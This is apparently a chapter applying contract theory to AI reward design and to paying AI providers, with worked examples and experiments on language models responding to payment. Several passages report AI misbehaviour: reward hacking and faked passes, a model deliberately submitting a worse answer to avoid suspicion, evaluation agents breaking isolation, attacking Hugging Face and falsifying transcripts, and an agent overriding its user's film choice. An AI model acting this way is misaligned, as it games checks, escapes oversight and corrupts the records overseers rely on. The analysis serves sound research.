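Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a designer can never finish adding the missing items to the reward. Legal scholars and economists have long held that people cannot write a contract that covers every circumstance. Nobody can think of everything, drafting takes effort, and a court cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Reward designers face similar problems. They also miss circumstances, engineering takes effort, and nobody yet knows how to make a system learn some of the things they want. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around a set of targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such misspecification as routine, predictable and largely unavoidable.

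A human agent already has interests of their own, while an AI system gets its goal from its designer. But when the reward the designer wrote differs from what she wanted, the system is in effect pursuing a different goal from hers, and the economics of conflicting interests applies here too.

One proposed remedy is to tie the reward to broader results. A system that tags photographs for a social network might also earn reward when the network grows or avoids bad publicity, since offensive tags would slow growth and attract bad publicity. This brings the reward closer to the value the system produces, but it also makes the reward depend on many things the system did not cause, so it is harder to determine during training which tags helped.

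Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and somebody puts a vase in her path. She walks around it because she knows she would have to pay for the breakage or might lose her job. Law and custom add these unwritten terms to her contract. A robot with the same reward knocks the vase over. In their main proposal, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need outside norms like these. They do not want designers to write in a fixed list, because breaking the vase may be right if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies. A present-day language model has learned enough about vases from text to supply the missing term, but whether it does so depends on its training, because the reward for boxes gives it no reason to.

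Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives general conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete measure leads to unlimited losses. These losses arise because what the measure covers and what it omits draw on the same resources, as speed and care did for the builder. The dissertation's theoretical solutions are to keep revising the incentives during the work and to limit how much the system changes the world.

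### A measure the agent can fake

The builder neglected part of the job but did the rest honestly. An agent might instead produce the measurement without doing any of the work, and a short proof shows that no contract helps in that case.

Let m be the measured output and v the value, and let a contract pay w(m) ≥ 0. Suppose that every known action with a positive expected value costs the agent something. The principal cannot rule out that the agent also has an imitation of each such action, which costs nothing, gives m the same probabilities and has no value. If it does, a useful action earns the agent E[w(m)] − c, where c is the action's cost, while its imitation earns E[w(m)], so the agent never chooses the useful action. Any action it does choose has an expected value of at most zero, and the principal may have to pay for it, so her expected payoff is at most zero. This is true of every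 contract w, linear or not, and of contracts that use several measures if the imitations reproduce the measures' joint probabilities.

In the earlier example, the agent would earn 50 under the half share by imitating the known action, compared with 25 by doing the job. The principal would lose 50 on average, although Carroll's formula guaranteed her at least 25. His theorem is still true, but the guarantee doesn't cover this case because it applies to payment for y and she has paid for m.

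A designer in the same position loses no money, but she gets nothing of value either. If useful work takes the system no effort, the system earns the same reward for working and for imitating. The KL formula then multiplies the probabilities of both responses by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the starting model.

| Response | Easier task, before | Easier task, after | Harder task, before | Harder task, after |
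|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine solution | 10% | 86% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Imitation that passes | 1% | 9% | 1% | 57% |
| Failure | 89% | 5% | 98.9% | 38% |

The figures are again for a reward of 1 for passing and a KL weight of 0.2. On the easier task, training mostly produces genuine solutions. On the harder one, the same reward mostly produces imitations, because the starting model produced them ten times as often as genuine solutions. On an impossible task, every pass is an imitation. Deductions for length increase the share of imitations if genuine solutions take longer. If a genuine solution loses 0.2 more than an imitation does, the ratio of imitations to genuine solutions rises by a further factor of e, about 2.7.

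### Caps, penalties and better measures

The theorem about unknown actions favors a straight line with no ceiling. A measure that the agent can fake calls for some different precautions.

Capping the reward removes the extra gain from faking a solution, but it also removes any extra reward for real work worth more than the cap. Suppose a genuine solution scores 1 and an imitation scores 3, because a fake's score has no natural limit. The starting model produces a genuine solution in 10 percent of tries and the imitation in one of 100,000. With a reward equal to the score and a KL weight of 0.2, the best policy produces the imitation about two thirds of the time. If the designer caps the reward at 1, the best policy produces the imitation about once in 10,000 tries and a genuine solution 94 percent of the time.

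Raising the KL weight from 0.2 to 1, without a cap, would have much of the same effect. Imitations would occur about once in 6,000 tries, but genuine solutions would reach only 23 percent, because the penalty holds back all learning, good and bad. The penalty also sets a general limit: no response can become more common than its starting probability times exp(αR/β), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.2, a response can become at most 148 times as common. Carroll's principal has no comparable limit, because she assigns no probabilities to the actions she does not know, whereas the designer gets them from the starting model. The limit protects the designer against strategies that the starting model would hardly ever try, but much less against a large family of small tricks that are common in total.

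The proof fails if faking output lowers the agent's own score enough. Suppose each faked unit lowers it by at least γ. As long as α is no higher than γ, faking adds nothing to the agent's total, and the designer can count on the earlier bound of E[y] − c/α. Although the reward is free to her, she should therefore raise α only as far as γ, because above that faking increases the agent's total. In the running example, this guarantees her 37.5 if γ is 0.4 and about 69 if γ is 0.8. If γ is below 0.25, any reward high enough to make the known action worthwhile also makes faking worthwhile.

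She can raise γ by checking a sample of the work and deducting points for fakes. Since limited liability doesn't apply, a large deduction can make up for infrequent checks, but not for fakes that the checks never catch. A system trained against the checks will tend to keep producing those fakes. Looking for suspiciously high scores has the same weakness. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model obtained correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious.

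Holmström and Milgrom found that a principal should restrict an agent's other activities most tightly when its main work is hard to measure. In training, that would mean keeping the grader and its files out of the system's reach, a precaution that does not involve the reward.

This is consistent with the advice to keep rewards linear, which applies to value rather than to the measured score. If the designer could estimate the average value of the responses that earn each score, she could set the reward in proportion to that estimate. If very high scores mostly came from fakes, the reward would level off or fall at the top, so capping the score can be the closest approximation to a reward that is linear in value. But she needs to know how common the fakes are, and training changes that, so an estimate from the starting model may be badly wrong by the end of the run.

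### Cheating in 2026

Cheating can now determine a model's test result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to find its 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. METR counted the model as cheating when it exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same standard setup.

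| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The model's behavior is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the scoring rule. A developer who rewarded every pass in a similar environment would be training with the scoring rule in the last row. METR adds that prompts and the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

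Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a common usage in which the term applies only to behavior that scored well under the reward the model trained on. Under that usage, an observer who sees a model cheat in a test also needs to know the training reward before calling it reward hacking. Here the term means raising the measured output without producing the intended value, which covers cheating in a test but doesn't establish its cause.

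In July 2026, AI agents running in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, examines the incident. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, so they could pass those tasks only by faking, as in the table of imitations above.

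The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers. The agents could already produce what looked like correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR understands that OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents were responding to a contract they had imagined. This fits the finding of Højmark and colleagues that beliefs about the grader can steer behavior. Unlike Carroll's agent, which cares only about its own payoff, some agents took part in experiments that put their own task at risk to gather information for the group.

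The records also need some caution, because a principal who relies on logs to learn what an agent did may be relying on something the agent can change. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their data was missing a small part of the activity.

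These cases show that a designer's list of known actions can be badly incomplete, as Carroll's model assumes. Each new case adds one entry to the list, but how many entries are still missing and how harmful they are remain unknown, and Carroll's guarantee is unchanged. The cases do cast doubt on one assumption behind that guarantee, that the principal pays for what she values.

They also leave open whether training produced the behavior. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask whether they can trace such misbehavior to particular reinforcement learning runs, and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Without that work, a drop in detected cheating would be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. But it warned that if later models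 appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection.

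## Buying work from AI providers

Unlike the designer of a training reward, a customer who hires an AI provider pays with her own money, so she has a reason to keep the payment low. The provider has real costs, and she can't see which model it chooses to run or how much computation it uses.

### What a price per token rewards

Suppose the customer wants answers to mathematics problems, and the provider can run either of two small models from Meta, Llama 3.2 1B (1 billion parameters) or Llama 3.2 3B (3 billion). Sreenivas and Larson measured how accurate each model is for a given number of tokens. In their units, one percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 to the customer. They assume that the smaller model costs the provider 0.005 per token and the larger one 0.020.

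If the customer pays 0.025 per token, a 600-token answer costs her 15. The provider earns 3 by running the larger model, which gets about 71 percent of the problems right at that length, and 12 by running the smaller one, which gets about 46 percent right. It could also let the smaller model's answer run to 1,200 tokens. That would double its profit to 24 and her bill to 30, but raise accuracy by only about 4 points. Payment depends on the number of tokens and not on the quality of the answer, so only the risk of losing the customer deters the provider from using the smaller model or padding its answers.

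That risk may be small. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) point out in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* that language models' answers vary by chance, so a poor answer does not prove that the provider used a poor model. A provider that summarizes medical notes could send some of them to a cheaper model, and the client would attribute the weaker summaries to chance. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* cites a study of auditing methods that found such substitution hard to detect from the answers alone. Better checks would need the provider to cooperate, for instance by sharing statistical data about its outputs or using special hardware that helps verify which model it ran.

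### A share of the answer's value

If the provider instead receives a share α of the answer's value, padding the answer costs it money. Sreenivas and Larson describe the accuracy that a model reaches with x tokens by the curve

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx)).

M is the accuracy the model approaches as the number of tokens grows, and k determines how fast it does so. For Llama 3B on mathematics problems, M is 82 percent and k is 0.00473, so the gap to 82 percent halves with every additional 147 tokens.

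One more token raises accuracy by k(M − q). This earns the provider αk(M − q) and costs it c. The first token brings the largest gain, αkM, so the provider does no work unless its share exceeds the activation threshold

τ = c/(Mk).

Above that threshold, the provider adds tokens until the gain from the next one has fallen to c. It stops at x = (1/k) ln(α/τ), where accuracy is M(1 − τ/α), and the customer keeps

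(1 − α) × M(1 − τ/α) = M(1 + τ − α − τ/α).

The sum of α and τ/α is smallest when the two are equal, as in Carroll's calculation. If the provider has only one model, the best share is therefore √τ, and the customer keeps M(1 − √τ)². For Llama 3B, τ is about 0.05, the best share is 0.23, and the customer keeps about 49.

Carroll's best share is also the square root of the smallest share that makes work worthwhile, and his guarantee has the same form. In his model, the factor 1 − τ/α describes the worst output an unknown action could bring, whereas here it describes what the provider actually chooses. The match is a coincidence that depends on the exponential accuracy curve. If accuracy grew with the square root of the number of tokens, the best share would be one half at any token price, as in Hurwicz and Shapiro's landlord problem.

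A provider with two models runs the one that earns it more profit at the offered share. That profit depends partly on burn-in, which is Sreenivas and Larson's term for the tokens a model spends before it reaches any answer. On the mathematics problems, burn-in is 134 tokens for Llama 1B, 177 for Llama 3B and about 1,000 for two DeepSeek models trained to reason at length. Since the provider pays for these tokens however good the answer is, burn-in raises the share at which the more expensive model becomes worth running. For the two Llama models, Sreenivas and Larson predict that the provider will switch to the stronger one at a share of 0.367. Without burn-in, the same figures would put the switch at about 0.22.

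The amounts below follow from their formulas and fitted curves, though they do not list them.

| Provider's share | Model it runs | Tokens per answer | Accuracy | Customer keeps | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Llama 1B | 513 | 43% | 37.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.23 | Llama 1B | 606 | 46% | 35.3 | 7.5 |
| Just under 0.367 | Llama 1B | 695 | 47% | 30.0 | 14 |
| Just over 0.367 | Llama 3B | 592 | 70% | 44.6 | 14 |
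| 0.6 | Llama 3B | 696 | 75% | 30.0 | 31.1 |

A share of 0.23 would be right if Llama 3B were the provider's only model. Because the provider can fall back on Llama 1B, the customer has to offer 0.367 to get the stronger model, which is still worthwhile for her. If she offers slightly less, she keeps 30 instead of 44.6, while a share of 0.41 would still leave her about 42. The consultant's tuned contract also had this defect, that a small error can cause a large loss, and a linear contract does not remove it when the agent chooses between a few quite different options.

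A customer also cannot always get the model she wants by adjusting the share. Sreenivas and Larson give an example with three models in which the middle one is barely better than the weakest but needs a much larger share to become active. The provider does not choose the middle model at any share up to 1.

### Measured accuracy and assumed prices

Sreenivas and Larson obtained the curves by running six open models on 2,962 competition mathematics problems from MATH and 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They recorded how many tokens each model used on each question and counted an answer as correct at a given token budget only if the model had finished within it. The exponential curve fits the results closely, with R² (the share of variation the curve explains) between 0.983 and 0.999.

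They set the cost of the weaker model in each pair at 0.005 and, for most pairs, chose a cost for the stronger model that would produce a switch at a share between 0 and 1. Because they did not measure the prices, the calibration shows that the accuracy curve is realistic but is little evidence of how often a real customer would face such a switch, or at what share.

Sreenivas and Larson next tested whether a provider that knew none of these formulas would learn to act in line with them. They used a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options gives the highest reward. In each of 2,000 rounds, it was given a random share and chose one of two models and one of 21 token budgets. Its reward was that share of the accuracy on 16 questions, minus the cost of the tokens.

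| Weaker and stronger model | MATH, predicted switch | MATH, learned switch | MMLU-Pro, predicted switch | MMLU-Pro, learned switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Llama 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, DeepSeek 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma E2B, Gemma E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.339 | 0.286 |
| Llama 1B, Gemma E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 | 0.520 | 0.592 |
| Llama 1B, DeepSeek 1.5B | 1.331 | Always weaker | 6.931 | Always weaker |
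| DeepSeek 1.5B, Gemma E4B | None | Always stronger | 0.410 | 0.409 |

If the predicted switch is above 1, no share would make the stronger model worth running. In the last pair on MATH, the provider does better with the stronger model at every share that covers its costs.

The learned values mostly lie within about 15 percent of the predictions, but a gap that small can still change which model a customer receives. A customer who offered the trained Llama provider the predicted 0.367 would have received the weaker model, because that provider did not switch until 0.409. Sreenivas and Larson also helped the algorithm by building the form of the theoretical profit function into the information it learned from. A simpler algorithm without this help showed similar trends but took longer. All the experiments used a single random seed.

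A second algorithm then played the customer against the trained provider. It tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds and settled close to the predicted best one. A customer with many similar jobs could find a good share this way without knowing the provider's costs, though the bad offers along the way would cost her money.

In a smaller test, prompted language models took the provider's place. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 35B and DeepSeek R1 70B each received the two Llama models' costs, a record of the last 20 rounds and an instruction to maximize profit. All three chose Llama 3B more often as the share rose, and their choices leveled off near the predicted switch. Below that point, Qwen and DeepSeek picked the stronger model too often, and all three used fewer tokens than would have maximized their profit. The profit figures leave out the cost of running these large models to choose, which could easily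 exceed the cost of answering the question.

### If the customer's list is incomplete

The customer in this study knows every model the provider can run, so the results show only that value-sharing contracts can work, not that they are robust or optimal.

Even if the list is incomplete, Carroll's formula gives the minimum she can count on when the provider's share is 0.367. The provider earns about 14 from the listed models at that share, so her minimum is (0.633/0.367) × 14, or about 24, whatever else the provider can do. For example, if it could reuse stored answers at no cost and these were right 40 percent of the time, it would switch to them because it would earn 14.7, and she would keep about 25.

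The share with the best guarantee is about 0.26, but it guarantees the customer only about 1 more than the share chosen for the listed models. At 0.26, a provider with only the listed models would run Llama 1B and leave her 34 instead of 44.6. For this pair, a customer who sets the share based on the listed models therefore gives up very little protection against unlisted ones. This may not hold for other pairs, and it assumes that the customer can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

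### Pass marks for a customer who does not know the costs

In Sreenivas and Larson's setup, the customer can look up what each AI model costs, but a firm that runs its own models keeps those costs private. Saig and colleagues study a customer who wants the best model every time. She knows which models the provider has and how well each one scores, but only an upper limit on how much more the best model costs than the others.

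If an answer can only pass or fail, the payment is easy to calculate. Suppose the best model passes 70 percent of the time and the next best 60 percent, and running the best one costs at most 1 cent more. A payment of t per pass gives the provider an average of 0.1t more for running the best model, so t has to be 10 cents to cover the extra cost. On a harder task, where the two models passed 50 and 20 percent of the time, about 3.3 cents would be enough. For a given cost difference, the payment depends on the gap between the models' pass rates, not on the task's difficulty. Saig and colleagues found this pattern with Meta's older Code Llama models, where the easier of two sets of programming problems needed higher payments because the models' pass rates were closer together.

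With more than two possible scores, the problem becomes one of statistical testing, in which an observer has to judge from a score which model produced it. Let ρ be the probability that a weaker model earns the payment divided by the probability that the best model does, taking the weaker model for which this ratio is highest. Saig and colleagues prove that the lowest expected payment is

b/(1 − ρ),

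where b is the limit on the difference in cost. In the first example, ρ is 0.6/0.7 and the formula gives 7 cents, which is 10 cents paid 70 percent of the time. If higher scores always point more strongly to a more expensive model, a pass mark achieves this minimum.

On both sets of programming problems, a customer who did not know the costs had to pay only about 15 percent more than one who did. The difference was about the same on a set of conversation tasks that GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10, where the cheapest contract paid only for top scores. When Saig and colleagues instead minimized the largest possible payment, the contract paid nothing for the lowest score, a basic fee for most answers and extra for the best. They estimated costs from electricity use, so the percentages are more informative than the amounts.

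This robustness is narrower than Carroll's because it allows the customer to be wrong about what the models cost but requires her list of models to be complete. In the first example, a provider that spends 1 cent on the best model earns 6 cents per answer. If it found a free way to pass 65 percent of the time, it would switch to that and earn 6.5 cents. The switch does little harm if a pass always means a correct answer, but it could do a lot if the new answers pass the grader and are useless to the customer.

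### Paying to look more closely

Every contract so far depends on somebody grading the work. Sreenivas and Larson show that a fixed grading cost doesn't change the best share, because the customer pays it whichever share she offers. She should hire the provider only if grading costs less than she would otherwise gain from the contract.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* lets the customer check a cheap signal before deciding whether to pay for a proper inspection. Its main example uses three old models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The cheap signal is whether an answer is longer than 250 characters, and the inspection is a human comparison of that answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The customer gains $2 if the answer wins.

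Under the best contract, the customer pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspection, but sends every short answer for inspection and pays $0.47 if it wins. Length works as a signal partly because GPT-4o mini, the cheapest of the three models, tends to write longer answers than GPT-4o. The contract leads the provider to run GPT-4o and leaves the customer $1.00 on average, 14 percent more than the best contract without this second step. If a provider learned to shorten GPT-4o mini's answers, the signal would weaken, so the customer would need to update the contract as models change.

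Inspection can also use up the whole gain from the work. Suppose good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the customer, who can recognize it only through an inspection that costs 1. She must pay 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection, which leaves her with no net gain.

The customer might try to save money by inspecting only some jobs, chosen at random. If she inspects one job in a hundred and pays 100 when the inspected work is good, a provider who does good work expects to earn 1 per job, while inspection costs her an average of only 0.01 per job. Inspecting one job in a thousand and paying 1,000 would save her more. She can always inspect less often and pay more, so no contract of this kind is the best one. Few customers could afford such large payments, and few providers would want to depend on them. The paper shows that a best contract does exist if an inspection can only lower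 the payment, or if the customer cannot commit in advance to how often she will inspect.

In a second example, a customer buys software repairs, and each additional test costs money. She first runs two tests and may then run eight more. When tests are cheap, she should run the extra eight if the first two both succeed. When tests cost more, she should run the extra eight only if the first two both fail, and she should never run them above a certain price.

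### Limits on spending

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) uses the word "contract" in a different sense. Its contracts specify the task, a budget for tokens, time and other resources, and the conditions for success, but set no payment. They are meant to prevent cases like one from late 2025, in which two AI agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

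In the main experiment, one AI agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With a token budget and at most three rounds of revision, the pair used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem. With no token budget and up to six rounds, it used 34,606. The standard deviation in the second case was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, so a few very long runs probably account for much of the difference. The success rate was 52.9 percent in the first case and 60 percent in the second. That difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of quality.

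A limit of this kind cannot stop a call to a model partway through, because the software gets the token count only when the call ends. In another experiment, one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 before the system halted it. Enforcing the limit also requires control of the software that runs the agent, which a customer who buys finished work from a provider usually doesn't have. Even if the customer could enforce a spending limit, it would give the provider no reason to run a better model.

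| Design | What the customer must know beforehand | What she must check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of value (Sreenivas and Larson) | Cost and accuracy curve of each model | Value of every answer |
| Payment by score (Saig and colleagues) | How each model scores, and a limit on cost differences | Score of every answer |
| Payment with optional inspection (*Adaptive Contracts*) | Each model's cost and scores, and the price of inspection | A cheap signal every time, quality sometimes |
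| Spending limits (Ye and Tan) | A reasonable budget for the task | Resources used, and whether the result meets set conditions |

Carroll's principal needs less advance knowledge than any of the customers in the first three rows, because she needs to know only one action the agent can take. But like them, she must be able to tell what the output is worth.

### Whose profit the contract appeals to

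All the payment schemes above assume that whoever chooses the model wants money. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen extend this assumption from the provider to the AI agent. An agent that pursues a goal behaves as if it were maximizing some quantity, and for paid work they think it natural for this quantity to rise with the quality of the work and fall with the computing power used. They also cite growing evidence that AI agents can understand and respond to economic incentives. They call the assumption "future-proof" because they expect better systems to behave more like the rational agents of economic theory.

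They concede that how an AI system responds to incentives is less clear than how a person does, and depends on its training. They also admit that they treat the agent and its provider as one. This simplification therefore matters most when the AI system, rather than the firm, decides how long to think. A more capable system may pursue its goal more consistently, but the provider still has to make its own profit the system's goal, and the customer's contract works only as well as the provider does this.

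### Prices for results

Bu and Ma (2026), whom Sreenivas and Larson cite, argue in a position paper that prices for AI agents should depend more on outcomes, because token prices give providers too little reason to make an effort that customers cannot see. But a price can depend on outcomes without being a share of their value. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* describes an online furniture retailer that pays a vendor $2 each time its AI agent resolves a customer's problem. The total payment is linear in the number of resolved problems, but the payment for each problem is pass-fail, since the vendor gets either $2 or nothing.

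Suppose resolving a question about a delivery is worth $8 to the retailer and resolving a warranty claim is worth $40. The vendor then receives $2 in either case, which is a quarter of the value of the first and a twentieth of the value of the second. If an extra $3 of computation would raise the chance of resolving a warranty claim from 30 to 90 percent, it would create $24 of value on average but bring the vendor only $1.20, so the vendor would not spend it. A quarter share would bring the vendor $6, which is more than the computation would cost.

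Separate prices for different results, like those in the Amazon guidance on recruitment, reduce this problem.

| Price | Form | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per resolved problem | Linear in a count, with a pass mark for each problem | Whether the problem is resolved |
| Fees per candidate screened and per hire | Linear in two counts | Whether a screening was successful |
| Share of the customer's savings | Linear in value, if savings are all she wants | What she would have spent otherwise |

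The party that makes this decision can make it in its own favor. If the vendor's software counts a problem as resolved once the customer stops writing, customers who give up in frustration count as successes. If the retailer decides, it saves $2 whenever it denies that a problem was resolved. A hire is harder to dispute, because the employer has to hire the person and pay them, but the fee is the same whether that person does well or badly. A fee based on a share of savings fits Carroll's model best in theory, but calculating it requires an estimate of what the buyer would have spent without the service.

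*The Pricing Conundrum* expects outcome-based pricing to coexist with other kinds until the result that triggers payment closely matches the value delivered. Legaltech Hub's *Outcome-Based Pricing in Legal Tech* advises most sellers of legal software to avoid outcome-based pricing, warning of complicated administration, unstable revenue and disputes over who deserves credit for a result.

Some faults appear only after the customer has paid. Software may pass its tests, for example, and fail a month later. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) therefore combines payment for outcomes with liability for defects. This works only if the provider can afford to pay money back.

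### Who bears the cost of computation

A provider that charges for results cannot be sure how much it will spend on computation. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig / May 5, 2026*, most of an AI agent's cost comes from rereading the record of its own work before every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to that record, the agent reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and 210,000 over twenty. Each step therefore costs more than the last, whereas Sreenivas and Larson assume a constant cost per token. The research scientist Jiaxin Pei adds that agents cannot predict their own token costs, and calls this the "fundamental bottleneck" for charging by results.

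A provider with many customers can average out some of this uncertainty because it only needs to know what a typical job costs. Averaging doesn't help if the provider has misjudged that cost, or if customers bring it their hardest work because they don't pay for failures.

Dalmia (2026) argues in *A Commodity Indexed Pricing Framework for Autonomous AI Agents* that pure outcome pricing exposes providers to catastrophic costs, and proposes a formula adapted from long-term contracts for liquefied natural gas. The price is the sum of a charge for infrastructure costs, a multiple of the value delivered and a constant. This formula resembles the contract that Carroll derives for a principal who can observe both an agent's output and the computation it uses.

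Sharing the cost can help a customer a great deal if she can verify it. Suppose she pays the provider a share β of the value V and refunds the fraction 1 − β of its costs C. Its profit is then

βV + (1 − β)C − C = β(V − C).

The provider now weighs value against cost as the two parties together would, however small β is. With the Llama figures, it would run the 3B model, creating a total surplus of about 62. At β = 0.1, the customer would keep about 55, compared with 44.6 under the best share alone.

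But if the provider reports its own costs, it gains 90 cents for every dollar of cost it makes up. A refund based on published token prices would stop it from inflating the price of tokens but not the number, so part of the old incentive to pad would return.

### Which customers can pay for results

Whether customers can pay for results therefore depends on what they can measure, and AI may change that. In *AI Agents and Consulting Service Pricing*, Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026) expect consultants' use of AI to make it harder at first for clients to judge the work behind a fee. Later, AI agents could make outcomes easier to measure as they become part of a client's operations.

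Pricing also depends on bargaining power. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen think that providers may keep charging for computation if they compete mainly on performance. They expect that if a few firms come to dominate the market, only customers large enough to set their own terms will get outcome-based prices. Outcome-based pricing could also spread because customers like it, and the researchers note that several prominent providers already promote it.

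## Experiments with language models as parties to contracts

A share of the output motivates only an agent that compares its pay with its costs. Researchers can test whether a language model does this by describing a job, stating what each choice pays and then varying the numbers.

Phelps and Ranson (2023) ran early tests of this kind on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which shopping agents sometimes overrode their principals' objectives. Phelps describes a similar conflict in *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, where a user wanted to watch a Nazi propaganda film and the agent chose a romantic comedy instead, citing OpenAI's ethical guidelines. Phelps attributes the choice to aims that the model acquired in training. Such a conflict suggests that a model can have its own reasons for preferring an action, but it doesn't show whether a payment would change the model's choice.

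Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025), cited in Dane Malenfant's *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had models choose among incentive, trust and bonus contracts and decide how much costly effort to exert. In experiments with people, economists usually use these names for a wage with a fine for detected shirking, a fixed wage paid on trust, and a wage with a bonus that the employer may withhold, none of which is a share of output.

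### Paying a model to help a teammate

Malenfant's own experiment does vary a share. Two agents each have a list of options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and it loses k points if it checks. It also gives up the chance to earn 0.35 points on a task of its own. The pair succeeds if both agents end up with their best safe option.

In the version closest to a linear contract, a script plays the partner, so the pair succeeds if the model checks and fails if it doesn't. Success is worth 1 point, and the model receives a share α of it. Checking therefore earns the model α − k, compared with 0.35 for doing its own task. An agent that maximizes its payoff should check when

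α > 0.35 + k.

The right side is the minimum share that covers the agent's cost, including the forgone 0.35. It never exceeds 0.75 in the experiment, so checking is always worthwhile for the pair as a whole.

Malenfant tested five models on 67 combinations of cost and share. Each model made 45 decisions per combination, for a total of 3,015. Each model also answered 1,005 questions about which choice paid more, and every model got at least 99.7 percent right. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model checked.

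| Model | Checking pays 0.05 less | Both pay the same | Checking pays 0.05 more | All cases where checking pays less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 68.9 | 100 | 0 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0 | 2.7 | 99.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 14.8 | 100 | 100 | 46.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 | 70.2 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 |

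Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly like the agent in the contract model. The share at which they began to check most of the time differed from the predicted share by an average of 0.013 for Sol and 0.024 for Nemotron. Carroll also assumes that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. Sol did this about two thirds of the time when it was indifferent, but Nemotron hardly ever did, so a principal who hired Nemotron would have to pay slightly more than the minimum.

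Fable checked nearly every time, regardless of how much it earned. In a typical explanation, it acknowledged that its own task paid 0.05 more and added, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain."

Opus responded to pay in a way that no version of the contract model predicts. It checked about 67 percent of the time when its share was zero, but only 15 percent of the time when its share was just too small to make checking worthwhile. A principal who raised the share from zero, but not enough to make checking worthwhile, would have paid more for less help. Opus's explanations suggest that it usually followed the stated payoffs when they were nearly equal, and more often put safety first when they were far apart. But an explanation that a model writes on request may not reflect why it made its choice.

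### The same models without a script

When a script plays the partner, the exact result of the model's choice is known in advance. In the full game, success also depends on what the other player does. If the cost of checking is between 0.15 and 0.30, the pair does better when both check than when neither does, but each player would earn more by leaving the checking to the other.

A purely self-interested player would stop checking when the cost of checking reached 0.15. Sol had followed its private payoff almost perfectly with a scripted partner, but in the full game it still checked 78 percent of the time at a cost of 0.20 and 80 percent at 0.25. Fable had almost always helped the scripted partner, but in the full game it checked 56 percent of the time when checking was free and 6 percent when it cost 0.15. These figures come from 45 games at each cost. A principal could not have predicted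 either model's behavior in one version of the game from its behavior in the other, even though the trade-off between pay and helping was similar.

Group size also affected how often Opus checked. When checking cost 0.10, Opus checked 90 percent of the time in pairs but only 15 percent of the time in groups of ten, where Sol still checked 96 percent of the time. Checking was worthwhile for each member of a group of ten if all the others also checked, but a single failure meant that no one received the team reward. An agent that doubted its teammates therefore had less reason to check, though Malenfant did not test whether this was why Opus checked less.

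A model can reduce its effort without responding to its incentives. As the cost of checking rose from 0 to 0.40, Muse's rate of checking fell from 77 to 3 percent, as theory would predict. But Muse did not switch to the work that paid better. It never collected the reward for its own task, and the share of its games with correctly formatted answers fell from 72 to 3 percent.

### A free action that the payoffs left out

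In these games, the models choose between two stated actions. Malenfant also built in a shortcut and did not tell the models about it. The unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so an agent could win without checking by taking the option with the second-highest.

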